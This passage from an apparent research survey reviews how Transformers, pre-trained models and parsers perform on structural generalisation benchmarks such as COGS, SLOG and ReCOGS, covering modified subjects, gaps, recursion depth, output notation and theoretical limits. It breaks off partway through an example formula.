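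### Pre-trained models on COGS

Yao and Koller fine-tuned BART and T5 on COGS and collected the scores of other published models. They also converted the data into two simpler tasks. In Syntax-COGS the model writes the sentence's syntax tree in brackets, and in POS-COGS it lists each word's part of speech. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Output | Model | 18 lexical types | Modified noun phrase, object to subject | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases |
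|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | BART | 91 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Formula | BART, given the correct tree | 93 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Formula | T5 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Formula | LeAR | 99 | 93 | 100 | 99 |
| Formula | AM-Parser | 100 | 78 | 100 | 99 |
| Tree | BART | 99 | 0 | 9 | 22 |
| Tree | T5 | 99 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Tree | Neural Berkeley Parser | 100 | 84 | 95 | 98 |
| Parts of speech | BART | 98 | 0 | 6 | 19 |
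| Parts of speech | T5 | 98 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Parts of speech | Lookup table | 92 | 92 | 98 | 100 |

LeAR and the AM-Parser first predict a tree and then compute the formula from it. The Neural Berkeley Parser searches for the best tree. The lookup table gives each word the part of speech it had most often in training.

T5 averaged 83% over all 21 generalisation types despite failing on the structural ones. COGS averages are a poor measure of structural generalisation, because a model that got every lexical item right and every structural item wrong would score 86%.

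Length could explain some of the failures on the two nesting types, but not those on modified subjects. "The cake on the table burned" has a shorter formula than "Noah ate the cake on the plate". All the pure seq2seq models in Yao and Koller's comparison, including several adapted to COGS, scored 0% on modified subjects. One other seq2seq model scored 100%, but it was trained on extra examples generated from an induced grammar. According to Moisio and colleagues, methods of this kind work by recovering the test samples and adding them to the training data.

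T5's mistakes on this type look like attempts to reuse a familiar pattern. For "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", the correct formula is:

`*baby(x1); *house(x7); baby.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND tray(x4) AND tray.nmod.in(x4, x7) AND scream.agent(x8, x1)`

T5 produced:

`*baby(x1); *house(x10); scream.agent(x2, x1) AND scream.theme(x2, x4) AND tray(x4) AND tray.nmod.in(x4, x7)`

The output still has the baby screaming and the tray in the house. But it gives the screaming event the number of the word "on", makes the tray the thing screamed, and omits the link between the baby and the tray. Apart from the stray `x10`, this is the formula for "The baby screamed a tray in the house". Although "scream" takes no object, that sentence's order of subject, verb, object, prepositional phrase is common in training. Yao and Koller likewise suggest that T5 prefers to reuse the pattern it learned for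 modified objects.

T5 made the same mistake in the simpler tasks. It labelled "on" as a verb in both its tree and its list of parts of speech. The list has eleven entries for a nine-word sentence. In an eleven-word sentence with that structure, the last noun would be word 10, which may be where `x10` came from.

The simpler tasks show that the failure is not peculiar to the COGS formulas, but its cause is less clear. The lookup table can only give one part of speech per word, in order, whereas T5 has to generate the whole list and can lose track of its position. T5 also scored 98% on the lexical types, so it had probably learned what kind of word "on" is. A better explanation is that T5 defaults to output sequences that were common in training. BART still scored 0% on modified subjects when its input included the correct tree, which fits this explanation. Yao and Koller's probes of BART's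 encoder also suggest that the decoder is the weak part.

### Answering questions in English

T5 was pre-trained mostly on ordinary text, so Yao and Koller also made QA-COGS, a version of the task with English answers. In the basic part, the model reads a sentence and a question and copies the answer from the sentence. For example, it might train on "Noah ate the cake on the plate. What did Noah eat?" and then have to answer "The cake on the plate burned. What was burned?"

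T5 answered 100% of the questions about modified subjects correctly, and BART answered 99%. T5 also scored 95% on nested clauses and 97% on nested prepositional phrases. A model could get high scores without analysing the sentence's structure, because the answer always occupies a predictable part of the sentence. To find a subject, for instance, it can copy everything to the left of the verb. T5's pre-training also included question answering, which may be why it did better than BART on nesting. The result does show that T5 can treat "the cake on the plate" as a unit when it only has to copy the phrase.

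The harder part of QA-COGS uses sentences in which copying by position fails:

- Oliver said that Noah discovers a boy and slept.
- Oliver said that Noah discovers a boy and sleeps.

In the first sentence Oliver slept, because "slept" matches the tense of "said". In the second, Noah sleeps. The correct answer is the clause that depends on "said", so it includes the last verb only in the second sentence. A similar set uses singular and plural verbs. In "Noah ate the cakes beside a plate that was cooked", the plate was cooked, but if "was" is changed to "were", the cakes were cooked.

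Each set has four combinations of tense or number. Yao and Koller trained models on three of them and tested on the fourth. T5 scored 16% on the tense set and 22% on the number set, though it was perfect on new sentences with the three training combinations. BART scored 37% and 14%, but it was unstable even on the training combinations. A version of BART that could choose only phrases from the correct tree scored 100%, but the correct tree is not normally available.

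This is strong evidence against a general ability to match verbs by agreement, but weaker evidence about new structures, because both ways of attaching the last verb occur in training and only the combination of tenses is new. The three combinations seen in training also fit a simpler rule. For example, if training lacks the case in which the first and last verbs are both in the present tense, a model could learn to leave out the last verb when both are in the past and to include it otherwise. This rule fits every training example and fails on every test item, which would explain why most of the scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing between the two readings.

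### What SLOG adds

Three structural types are too few to show what kinds of structure are difficult. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) keeps those three and adds fourteen more, many of them involving gaps. A gap is the position where a reader interprets a phrase that appears elsewhere in the sentence. In "What did Emma see?", "what" comes first but stands for the object that would normally follow "see".

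| Category | Types | Training example | Test example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nesting depth | 6 | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table. | Ava saw the cat on the mat on the floor in the office. |
| Modified noun phrase in a new role | 4 | Noah saw the cat that froze. | The cat that froze smiled. |
| New gap position | 2 | Who did Emma love? | Who did Emma give a cake to? |
| New kind of question | 5 | What did Emma see? | What did Emma give to the cat? |

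The training set has 32,755 examples. It combines the COGS data with new sentences, including relative clauses on direct objects ("Liam saw the cat that Emma held") and simple questions about subjects and direct objects ("Who saw the cat?"). Li and colleagues also added 100 free-standing noun phrases with a prepositional phrase and 100 with a relative clause. In these phrases, a modified noun occurs outside the object position and at the start of the input, which answers part of the objection that the COGS training data is too narrow.

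Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, wrongly says the training data has no relative clauses or questions. This mistake affects Wei's explanation of why the parser failed on questions such as "What did a mouse award to a girl?" Wei reasoned that no training question asks about a verb's object, but the training data includes "What did Emma see?" A weaker form of the explanation could still hold, because the training data has no such questions with verbs like "award" and "give".

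SLOG also uses a more lenient score than exact match, one that ignores both the order of the terms and the numbering of the variables. For "What did the baby eat?", these two formulas are equivalent:

- `eat.theme(x4, ?) AND eat.agent(x4, x3) AND baby(x3)`
- `eat.agent(x3, x6) AND eat.theme(x3, ?) AND baby(x6)`

Li and colleagues sort the terms alphabetically and renumber the variables by a fixed rule before comparing formulas, so that differences in term order or variable numbering don't count as errors. This raised T5's overall score from 23.4% to 40.6%. On passive questions such as "Who was helped by Emma?", its score rose from 20.3% to 100%, so nearly all its apparent errors there were differences in notation.

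Under the lenient score, a Transformer trained from scratch scored 27.1% overall, T5 40.6%, LLaMA 40.1% and the AM-Parser 70.8%. LLaMA, a decoder-only model with seven billion parameters, was about thirty times the size of T5 but did no better. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) reports the highest score since then, 90.7%, for a parser with fixed rules for combining words and a larger pre-trained encoder.

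### Modifiers and short dependencies

Whether models handle a modifier correctly depends heavily on its position. The second column of the table below shows whether the modifier puts another noun or verb between the main verb and one of its arguments, such as its subject or object. The scores are percentages.

| Test sentence | Something in between? | Transformer | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
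| A fish was given to a cat on the mat. | no | 95.5 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 93.6 |
| Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat. | no | 22.9 | 50.5 | 75.5 | 100.0 |
| Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish. | yes | 4.5 | 9.7 | 36.3 | 77.9 |
| A cat on a mat ate a fish. | yes | 0.0 | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 |
| A fish was given to a cat that slept. | no | 72.0 | 74.2 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| Emma gave a fish to a cat that slept. | no | 27.0 | 38.9 | 72.7 | 99.3 |
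| Emma gave a cat that slept a fish. | yes | 7.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 28.9 |
| A cat that slept ate a fish. | yes | 0.0 | 0.2 | 29.4 | 51.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that Transformers are biased towards short dependencies, so they tend to connect a verb to a nearby noun. For "A cat on the mat froze", models often treated the mat as the thing that froze. For "Emma gave a cat that slept a fish", they treated the fish as an object of "slept" instead of "gave".

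Distance does not explain all the errors, though. In "Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat", nothing separates the verb from its arguments, yet the Transformer trained from scratch got only 22.9% of such sentences right. It typically attached "on the mat" to "a fish" instead of "a cat". Li and colleagues suggest that it had learned to attach a prepositional phrase to the noun phrase directly after the verb, a rule that fits the training data.

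In *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, Bruns (2025) measured the nearest-noun error more directly. Bruns first wrote a program by hand in RASP, a language whose programs correspond to computations a Transformer can carry out. The program matches sentences against 19 flat patterns without building trees. It needs a special rule to skip nouns after a preposition when finding a verb's arguments. On a version of COGS with revised formulas, the program got 92% of the modified subjects and all the other types right.

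Bruns predicted that a Transformer without this rule would choose the noun nearest the verb, and tested this on ten trained Transformers. The analysis covered sentences with one verb and a modified agent before it, where the model got exactly one part of the formula wrong. That part was the agent in 765 cases, and in 740 of them (97%) the model had chosen the nearest noun.

This confirms the bias for one kind of error but leaves out formulas with several mistakes, which Bruns says are common. T5's formula for the screaming baby, for example, has the right agent but several mistakes elsewhere. Since the hand-written program does so well without trees, a high score on COGS would not prove that a model represents sentences as trees.

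Bruns also added training sentences with a modifier on the indirect object, as in "Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish". Accuracy on modified subjects was 22%, compared with about 20% without the added sentences, a difference within the variation between runs. The Transformers did not generalise from modifiers in two positions to modifiers in a third. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) studies how a Transformer internally processes modifiers in the same two positions.

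Parsers can have trouble with modified subjects too. Wei's system without hand-written rules scored 0% on subjects with a prepositional phrase in all ten runs, even though it used a pre-trained encoder. Wei's explanation is that the training data has modifiers only to the right of a verb, so the system never learned to handle one on the left. Pre-training on ordinary text doesn't solve the problem for T5 either.

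### Gaps in questions and relative clauses

Results on gaps are harder to explain with a single bias, because models with similar overall scores fail on different sentences. The scores are again percentages.

| Test sentence | What is new | Transformer | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noah saw the cat that Emma gave a cake to. | gap at the indirect object of a relative clause | 4.7 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
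| Who did Noah give the cake to? | gap at the indirect object of a question | 42.4 | 0.4 | 73.5 | 41.4 |
| Who froze? | subject question with a new class of verb | 97.1 | 98.1 | 93.3 | 99.8 |
| What was frozen? | passive question | 31.9 | 100.0 | 15.3 | 100.0 |
| What did the boy give to Liam? | object question with "give" | 16.0 | 98.5 | 8.6 | 29.4 |
| What did the cat on a table see? | question with a modified noun phrase | 17.8 | 36.8 | 20.8 | 55.6 |
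| What did Emma say that the cat found? | gap inside an embedded clause | 4.9 | 24.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

Many errors repeat formula parts that are frequent in training. When the gap was at the indirect object, T5 usually treated it as a direct object. In 94.6% of its answers to questions like "Who did Noah give the cake to?", it wrote a term of the form `theme(x, ?)`, which occurs in training, instead of `recipient(x, ?)`, which does not. Similarly, for "Ella cooked the servant that Emma gave a tool to", the models wrote formulas in which Emma gives the servant to the tool.

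The Transformer trained from scratch and LLaMA often wrote an ordinary variable instead of the question mark that stands for "who" or "what", as they did for "What was eaten by Emma?" In the training data, themes have an ordinary variable 20 times as often as a question mark, which may explain the error. But frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because T5 was fine-tuned on the same data and got every passive question right.

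In "What did Liam say that the bear painted?", the gap is in a different clause from "what". T5 and LLaMA usually left out the term for the thing painted, while the Transformer trained from scratch tended to treat "that" as the start of a relative clause. The AM-Parser scored zero because the version that Li and colleagues used cannot build trees with crossing links, and this sentence needs such a tree.

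Some of these averages come from runs with very different scores. The AM-Parser's 41.4% on indirect-object questions has a standard deviation of 42.4 points over five runs, so the average is a poor predictor of any single run's score.

Other averages combine different structures. Questions with modified noun phrases include "Who ate a cake on the table?", where the modifier is in a familiar position and all models got more than 80% right. They also include questions with a modified subject, where T5 and the Transformer trained from scratch scored close to zero and LLaMA about 5%. Wei's system without hand-written rules scored 41.4% on questions with modified noun phrases overall. When Wei sorted these questions by the position of the gap and the form of the verb, the system had got every question right in six of the ten groups and none right in the other four.

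## Recursion deeper than in training

The sentences in any training set have a maximum depth of recursion, but English grammar sets no limit. Anyone who understands "Emma said that Noah left" can also understand "Liam knew that Emma said that Noah left", and can keep adding clauses. Two of the 21 types in COGS and six of the 17 in SLOG test whether a model can handle sentences deeper than those in training, or sentences at a depth that training skipped.

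### Tail recursion and centre embedding

In tail recursion, each new phrase comes at the end of the phrase that contains it. Both benchmarks use two kinds, shown here at depth 2:

- Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table.
- Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced.

The first sentence is ambiguous in English, but the benchmarks always give it the nested reading, in which the bottle is on the table.

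SLOG adds centre embedding, in which the new phrase goes in the middle of the old one. These sentences have depths 1 and 2:

- Eva saw the mouse that the cat held.
- Eva saw the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held.

The verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects. A reader has to remember the cat while working out that the dog chased it, and only then learns that the cat held the mouse. With tail recursion, the reader doesn't have to hold a subject in memory this way, because they can deal with each clause or phrase in turn.

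Li and colleagues cite corpus research showing that recursion in natural language rarely goes deeper than five levels and that centre embedding generally stops at two. SLOG tests recursion up to twelve levels deep because deeper sentences remain grammatical and the benchmark is meant to test knowledge of grammar rather than imitate human memory. Deep centre embedding is also useful for testing pre-trained models, because ordinary text probably contains almost none beyond three levels, so the models are unlikely to have seen it.

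### What the missing depth controls for

COGS has depths 0 to 2 in its training data and 3 to 12 in its generalisation set. Every test sentence is therefore deeper, and usually longer, than the training sentences of its type. Yao and Koller found that BART's accuracy on nested prepositional phrases fell quickly as depth increased, and that the main error on both kinds of nesting was output that was not long or deep enough. A model that cannot write long formulas would fail in the same way, even if it had learned the recursive rule.

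SLOG separates the two explanations by skipping a depth. Its training data has depths 0 to 2 and depth 4, and its generalisation set has depth 3 and depths 5 to 12. A sentence with three nested phrases is shorter than a similar one with four, so length cannot explain a failure at depth 3. Li and colleagues also divided the deeper test items by the length of the correct formula. The longest formula has 229 tokens in training and 599 in the generalisation set. The table gives accuracy in per cent under SLOG's lenient score.

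| Construction | Test items | Transformer from scratch | T5 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | depth 3 | 98.7 | 93.1 | 98.9 |
| | depths 5–12, up to 229 tokens | 29.3 | 37.0 | 46.0 |
| | depths 5–12, over 229 tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "That" clauses | depth 3 | 55.2 | 60.9 | 98.1 |
| | depths 5–12, up to 229 tokens | 3.0 | 17.7 | 40.2 |
| | depths 5–12, over 229 tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
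| Centre embedding | depth 3 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 50.7 |
| | depths 5–12, up to 229 tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | depths 5–12, over 229 tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The AM-Parser scored at least 99.5% on all six types.

No Transformer got any of the deeper items right when the item needed a formula longer than any in training. T5 got 16.6% of all the deeper prepositional phrases right and 37.0% of those within the training length, which implies that only about 45% of the items were within it. The same calculation gives about 30% for "that" clauses, so most of the deeper items of both kinds needed a longer formula than any in training.

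But the models also do badly on formulas of familiar length, so length is not the only problem. These averages do not show how accuracy changes across the new depths. T5 might do well at depth 5 and fail completely at depth 7, or do poorly at every new depth.

All three models can handle prepositional phrases at depth 3, which was missing from training, but two of them struggle with "that" clauses at this depth. On centre embedding, the Transformer trained from scratch scored zero at depth 3 even though it had trained on depths 1, 2 and 4. T5 and LLaMA gave some correct answers there, but these all differed from the reference in the order of terms or the numbering, so both models scored zero under strict exact match.

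Experiments on arithmetic suggest one reason why a model might fail at a depth between two it saw in training. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, trained networks to add a series of numbers modulo a fixed number, and measured how many examples each network needed. Learning the task at one length helped a Transformer little at other lengths, and sometimes made it worse at them. If Transformers also learn a separate procedure for each depth of centre embedding, they will have none for the depth that training skipped.

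Recurrent networks shared much more between lengths in these experiments, but this did not help them on COGS. In the baseline runs reported in *ReCOGS*, an LSTM got 0.2% of the nested clauses and 4.1% of the nested prepositional phrases right. Part of the reason may be that a seq2seq parser reads the whole sentence before it writes anything. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that recurrent networks also failed on longer series when they had to read all the numbers before writing the running totals.

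The notation affects the depth scores as well. Li and colleagues repeated their experiments with a compact notation that has no variables, in which "A cat slept" becomes `sleep(agent=cat)`. The scores for depths 5 to 12, without any division by length, were:

| Construction | Notation | Transformer from scratch | T5 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | with variables | 13.1 | 16.6 | 20.6 |
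| | without variables | 7.8 | 63.0 | 90.9 |
| "That" clauses | with variables | 0.9 | 5.3 | 12.1 |
| | without variables | 1.0 | 46.2 | 44.1 |
| Centre embedding | with variables | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | without variables | 0.0 | 7.8 | 9.4 |

With the compact notation, the pre-trained models improved greatly on tail recursion, but the Transformer trained from scratch did not. At depth 3, T5 and LLaMA were nearly perfect on all three constructions. Li and colleagues warn against comparing scores directly between the two notations, because the compact one cannot express some distinctions in meaning. But the sentences were equally deep in both, so much of the pre-trained models' trouble with tail recursion came from the formulas they had to write.

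### Adding length without adding depth

In *ReCOGS*, Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts point out a more specific problem with long formulas. COGS numbers its variables by word position, so a sentence longer than any in training needs numbers that the model has never seen. If 47 is the highest number in training, the network's vector for 48 is still as random as it was before training. The same is true of the vectors that encode each token's position in some Transformers. A network could therefore have learned the recursive rule and still be unable to write the answer.

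They tested this by joining existing training examples together. Joining "A cat smiled" and "A dog slept", for instance, gives a six-word input with this output, if one ignores punctuation:

`cat(x1) AND smile.agent(x2, x1) AND dog(x4) AND sleep.agent(x5, x4)`

The variable numbers in the second sentence increase by three because its words come three positions later. The joined examples are longer and use higher numbers, but no phrase in them is more deeply nested than before. Wu, Manning and Potts added between 256 and 3,072 such examples to the COGS training data. They then trained an LSTM with about nine million parameters and a Transformer with about four million, both from scratch, and ran each experiment 20 times.

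Without the added examples, the Transformer scored 0.4% on nested clauses and 8.4% on nested prepositional phrases. With them, both networks far surpassed the best published seq2seq model, which had scored 25% and 35%. Wu, Manning and Potts conclude that the models had failed on nested clauses largely because the training data lacked long sequences, and that they now seemed "very capable" of handling new depths.

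A later replication suggests that last phrase is too strong. Bruns retrained the same kind of Transformer on a version of the revised benchmark that keeps word positions as variable numbers. This version's training data includes joined examples, and its sentences and formulas differ in several other ways. The network got 52.4% of the nested clauses and 40.2% of the nested prepositional phrases right, compared with 0.4% and 8.4% before. It still failed on about half of the items, so it had not mastered the rule.

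For prepositional phrases, the gap between these results and SLOG's is small, though the two appear to conflict because models in SLOG still failed when the formula was no longer than those in training. The Transformer trained from scratch on SLOG got 29.3% of the items of familiar length right, compared with 40.2% in Bruns's replication, which also included the easier depths 3 and 4.

The gap for "that" clauses is much larger, at 3.0% against 52.4%, and several differences between the experiments could contribute to it:

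- **Amount of long data.** Wu, Manning and Potts added up to 3,072 joined examples. In SLOG, 229 tokens is only the length of the longest training formula, and there may be few others near it.
- **The word "that".** COGS uses "that" only to introduce clauses such as "that Noah left". SLOG also uses it in relative clauses such as "the cat that froze", and its small Transformer confused the two uses in questions. The same model got only 55.2% of the "that" clauses right at depth 3.
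- **Test depths.** The COGS test starts one level beyond the training data, at depth 3. The deeper SLOG test starts at depth 5.
- **Formulas.** The version that Bruns used removes redundant symbols and writes the roles of nouns differently.

The two findings are compatible. A shortage of long examples explains much of the failure on tail recursion in COGS, but results on SLOG show that training on outputs of the right length is not always enough. *ReCOGS* also does not test centre embedding, because COGS has none. Adding joined sentences to the SLOG training data and scoring each depth separately would test the length explanation directly, but neither study did this.

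### Depth and length in logical formulas

Artificial formulas can vary in depth while length stays fixed, which is hard to do with English sentences. In *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, Zhiyuan He (2026) trained a GPT-2 model from scratch to compute the value of formulas built from AND, OR and NOT. Each operator comes after its inputs, so `01*1+` means "(0 AND 1) OR 1", which equals 1. Length is the number of operators, and depth is the number of nested levels. The training formulas had at most five operators, and therefore a depth of at most five.

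The table gives a selection of the accuracy scores in per cent. Guessing would score 50%.

| Depth | 5 operators | 6 operators | 7 operators | 10 operators | 13 operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 86 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| 5 | 98 | 82 | 57 | 62 | 56 |
| 6 | – | 64 | 54 | 54 | 58 |
| 7 | – | – | 48 | 51 | 52 |

Across the full results, accuracy had an average correlation of −0.92 with depth but only −0.21 with length. The paper concludes that depth is a far greater challenge than length.

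The scores do not support so strong a conclusion. At depth 5, which the model had seen in training, accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when the number of operators rose from five to seven. With seven operators, increasing the depth from 5 to 7 lowered accuracy by only nine more points. Correlation measures how steady a trend is, not how large, so it is weak for length because accuracy drops sharply just beyond the training length and then levels off. Each correlation with depth is also computed from only three or four scores. Depth does have an effect of its own, since accuracy on ten operators falls from 80% at depth 4 to 51% at depth 7, but in this experiment unfamiliar length lowered accuracy at least as much.

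To see how the network computes its answer, he also applied the output layer to each of the six internal layers. For a formula of depth 2, the right answer had a score of 0.89 by the third layer. For one of depth 5, the score was only 0.33 at the fourth layer and rose to 0.85 at the fifth. This fits the idea that a Transformer works through a formula level by level in successive layers, although the evidence comes from only five formulas.

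If so, a network with more layers should handle deeper formulas, but models with four and eight layers never differed by more than one percentage point at any depth. Bruns cites a similar result for COGS, where structural scores stayed near zero with as many as 32 layers. Extra layers may make deeper computation possible, but nothing in the training data rewards a network for using them that way.

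He's remedy is to put the repetition outside the network. One model finds the parts of a formula that are ready to evaluate, a second replaces them with their values, and the program repeats these two steps until a single value is left. At depth 12, this method got 66.7% of the Boolean formulas right, compared with 51.8% for an ordinary Transformer. The improvement is modest, considering that the experimenter supplied the recursive procedure and the models only had to carry out single steps.

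### Why Transformers might be unable to learn recursion

A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of steps in sequence each time it produces a token. Theorists study this kind of limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that take in true-or-false values and put one out. Two classes of problem matter here:

- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of steps, however long the input is. The circuits may get wider as the input grows, and a single gate can check whether most of its inputs are true, however many there are.
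- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits can solve when the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Each doubling of the input then allows a fixed number of extra steps. Each gate takes at most two inputs.

Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Theorists generally assume that the reverse is false, and the arguments below rely on this assumption. Earlier work showed that a Transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC0. Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating formulas with AND, OR and NOT is as hard as any problem in NC1. If the two classes differ, no Transformer can evaluate all such formulas in a single pass.

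Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, builds on these results to argue that Transformers cannot learn structural generalisation at all. The argument has five premises:

1. Structure is compositional, which means that a finite set of operations combines values from a finite set.
2. Generalisation is unbounded. A system has the ability only if it gets every expression right, at any depth.
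3. Working out the meaning of sentences includes evaluating Boolean formulas. Wei constructs a fragment of English with sentences such as "either both true and it is not the case that false or false", whose meaning is simply the value true or false.
4. Even when Transformers write out intermediate steps before answering, which is known as chain of thought, they can learn to generalise to all lengths only on problems in TC0.
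5. TC0 is smaller than NC1.

A Transformer can therefore at best learn what Wei calls a "mirage", a function that matches the true rule only on a limited range of sentences. Wei uses this to explain a finding that Yao and Koller report. A model trained on additional, deeper examples scored 100% on COGS but could handle nesting only as deep as those examples.

The fourth premise comes from Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, and their result is narrower than Wei's use of it suggests. They analyse an idealised learner rather than ordinary training, and assume it finds a simple Transformer consistent with all the training examples up to a certain length. For a problem outside TC0, they prove that generalisation from training length n to some greater length fails for infinitely many values of n, but the theorem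 does not specify how much greater. Wei's restatement omits this qualification, which makes the result seem to apply to any increase in length. The theorem gives no reason to expect failure at twice the training length, or at depth 5 after training on depth 4.

The theorem also assumes a fixed set of symbols. Kraus and colleagues prove that the barrier disappears if the set can grow with the problem. They put a unique marker, called a signpost, next to each symbol in the input so that the model can refer back to it. In the same idealised setting, a Transformer can then learn to carry out any computation at any length. They also trained small Transformers with ordinary methods on sequences of up to 30 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 60. Signposts clearly improved accuracy on longer Boolean formulas.

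Wei replies that an unlimited set of symbols conflicts with the first premise, that language makes infinite use of finite means. But COGS itself needs an unlimited set if depth is unlimited, because longer sentences need higher variable numbers and each number is a separate symbol. These numbers appear only in the output, so they are not equivalent to signposts, but the theorem's assumption still does not fit the task.

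### Writing a formula is easier than evaluating it

A larger gap in the argument lies between the third premise and the benchmarks. COGS and SLOG ask a model only to write a sentence's formula, never to compute whether the sentence is true. Wei's own example shows how different these tasks are. Take the sentence again:

"either both true and it is not the case that false or false"

Replace "either" with OR, "both" with AND and "it is not the case that" with NOT, and leave out the words "and" and "or". The result is a correct formula with each operator in front of its inputs:

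`OR AND true NOT false false`

This takes one replacement at a time, from left to right, and works at any depth. Finding out whether the formula is true requires combining the values level by level. Buss proved that this second task is hard, but semantic parsing does not include it. COGS also does not meet the first premise, which requires a finite set of values, because every new sentence has a new formula. Wei leaves open which types in COGS and SLOG are as hard as evaluating Boolean formulas. Until someone answers that question, the impossibility result does not apply to them.

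There is direct evidence that a Transformer could handle tail recursion. Bruns's hand-written RASP program for the revised version of COGS got both nested types entirely right, at depths of up to 12. It produces one token of the formula, adds it to the output and runs again, so the number of steps grows with the length of the formula. Each step only has to find the next link in the chain. In "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", for example, it connects "said" to "knew" and then "knew" to "danced". The same rule works at every depth, limited only by the number of word positions the program can represent.

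This shows that the task is possible, but it doesn't show that a network will learn it from examples. Bruns supplied the rules and each word's part of speech, and could not say how many layers an equivalent network would need. The trained Transformers in the same study evidently learned a less general solution. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey of theoretical work, attributes failures of this kind to the architecture and "not merely" to training or data. For tail recursion at the depths in COGS, the evidence points more to training and data as the cause, because a suitable program exists and joining training sentences together greatly improved the scores without changing the architecture.

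The theorem concerns unlimited depth, so it cannot explain why the actual models scored so low on SLOG, which tests recursion only to depth 12. Wei grants that a function in TC0 can pass any finite test, if necessary by storing all the answers, so the theorem would allow a Transformer to score 100%. Wei also argues that depth 12 and unlimited depth are the same requirement, since a rule that holds at depth 12 has no reason to stop at 13. This is a fair account of why the benchmarks include such deep sentences, but the theorem supports only the conclusion that no score on a finite test can prove that a model has learned the unlimited rule.

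Theoretical limits are most likely to matter for centre embedding, because it works like matching brackets. In "the cat that the dog chased held", each subject opens a bracket and each verb closes the most recent one. Yao and Koller cite a 2020 proof by Michael Hahn that Transformers cannot learn to tell correctly bracketed strings from incorrect ones, but that result, too, concerns strings of unlimited length. With at most twelve levels and a fixed number of bracket types, only finitely many combinations of brackets can be open at once, so a large enough network could in principle track them all.

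Bruns's program doesn't settle the question for centre embedding, because its flat rules cannot pair subjects with verbs in reverse order. The experiments don't settle it either. With the compact notation, T5 got 99.8% of centre embeddings right at depth 3 but only 7.8% at depths 5 to 12, and nobody has yet tried training it on the kind of longer sentences that helped with tail recursion.

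## How the output format and the training data affect the scores

Joining training sentences raised the scores on nested clauses without changing the network. *ReCOGS* extends this approach to other parts of COGS. It changes the formulas or the training sentences and, as before, trains small networks from scratch. Many formulas can express the same meaning, so a score that depends on which one the benchmark requires measures something besides the ability to interpret sentences.

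### Redundant symbols

COGS writes each variable as three tokens: the letter x, an underscore and a number. Only the number differs between variables, so Wu, Manning and Potts deleted the other two tokens throughout the data. One of the lexical types tests names that appear as subjects in training and as objects in the test, such as "Lina" in "Lina gave the bottle to John" and then "A cat rolled Lina". After this change, the Transformer's accuracy on that type rose from 74.4% to 91.9%.

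They attribute this to frequency. In the training formulas, x follows a comma 44,846 times, while "Emma", the most common name, does so only 4,279 times. A decoder that has just written `roll.theme(x2,` therefore tends to write another x when it should write "Lina". Without the prefix, the alternatives to a name are many different numbers, none as frequent as x was.

The effect is uneven. An LSTM stayed at about 5% on the same type, and removing the parentheses as well lowered the Transformer's score to 86.0%. These deletions also did little to improve scores on the structural types.

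### Variables numbered by word position

The more serious problem concerns sentences like "The cake on the table burned", on which every ordinary seq2seq model had scored about zero. COGS numbers variables by word position, and modifiers in the training data always follow the verb, so their variables always have fairly high numbers. In this sentence the modifier comes before the verb, so its variables need low numbers and the `nmod` term must come directly after the semicolons. No training formula has the term there, and neither did any of the model outputs that Wu, Manning and Potts examined.

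They tried three additions to the training data:

- **Fronted objects.** In 5% of the sentences with a prepositional phrase, the object moves to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lended".
- **Filler words.** One to three instances of "um" appear at random places in 5% of such sentences, which shifts the numbers of the words after them.
- **Participial phrases.** In 15% of the sentences, a noun has a modifier such as "painting the spaceship". These occur on subjects as well as objects. The formulas mark them with a new symbol, `acl`, or in an easier version with the familiar `nmod`.

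The table gives accuracy on modified subjects in per cent, averaged over 20 runs.

| Added to the training data | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fronted objects | 18.6 | 8.1 |
| Fronted objects and filler words | 20.5 | 8.7 |
| Participial phrases with `acl` | 24.7 | 54.9 |
| Participial phrases with `nmod` | 82.7 | 88.7 |

Wu, Manning and Potts conclude that the numbering of variables accounts for most of the earlier failure. The table supports a weaker claim, because the additions also teach the network other things. The formula for the fronted sentence is:

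`*box(x1); *tent(x4); box.nmod.in(x1, x4) AND lend.theme(x7, x1) AND lend.recipient(x7, Emma)`

It has low numbers, but it also gives the network an `nmod` term first, followed by a verb whose theme is x1. The burning cake example requires that order, and the Transformer still failed on about four fifths of the test items.

The easier participial version goes further. Compare a training sentence, "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", with a test sentence, "A cake on the table burned":

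- `*spaceship(x4); leaf(x1) AND leaf.nmod.paint(x1, x4) AND freeze.theme(x5, x1)`
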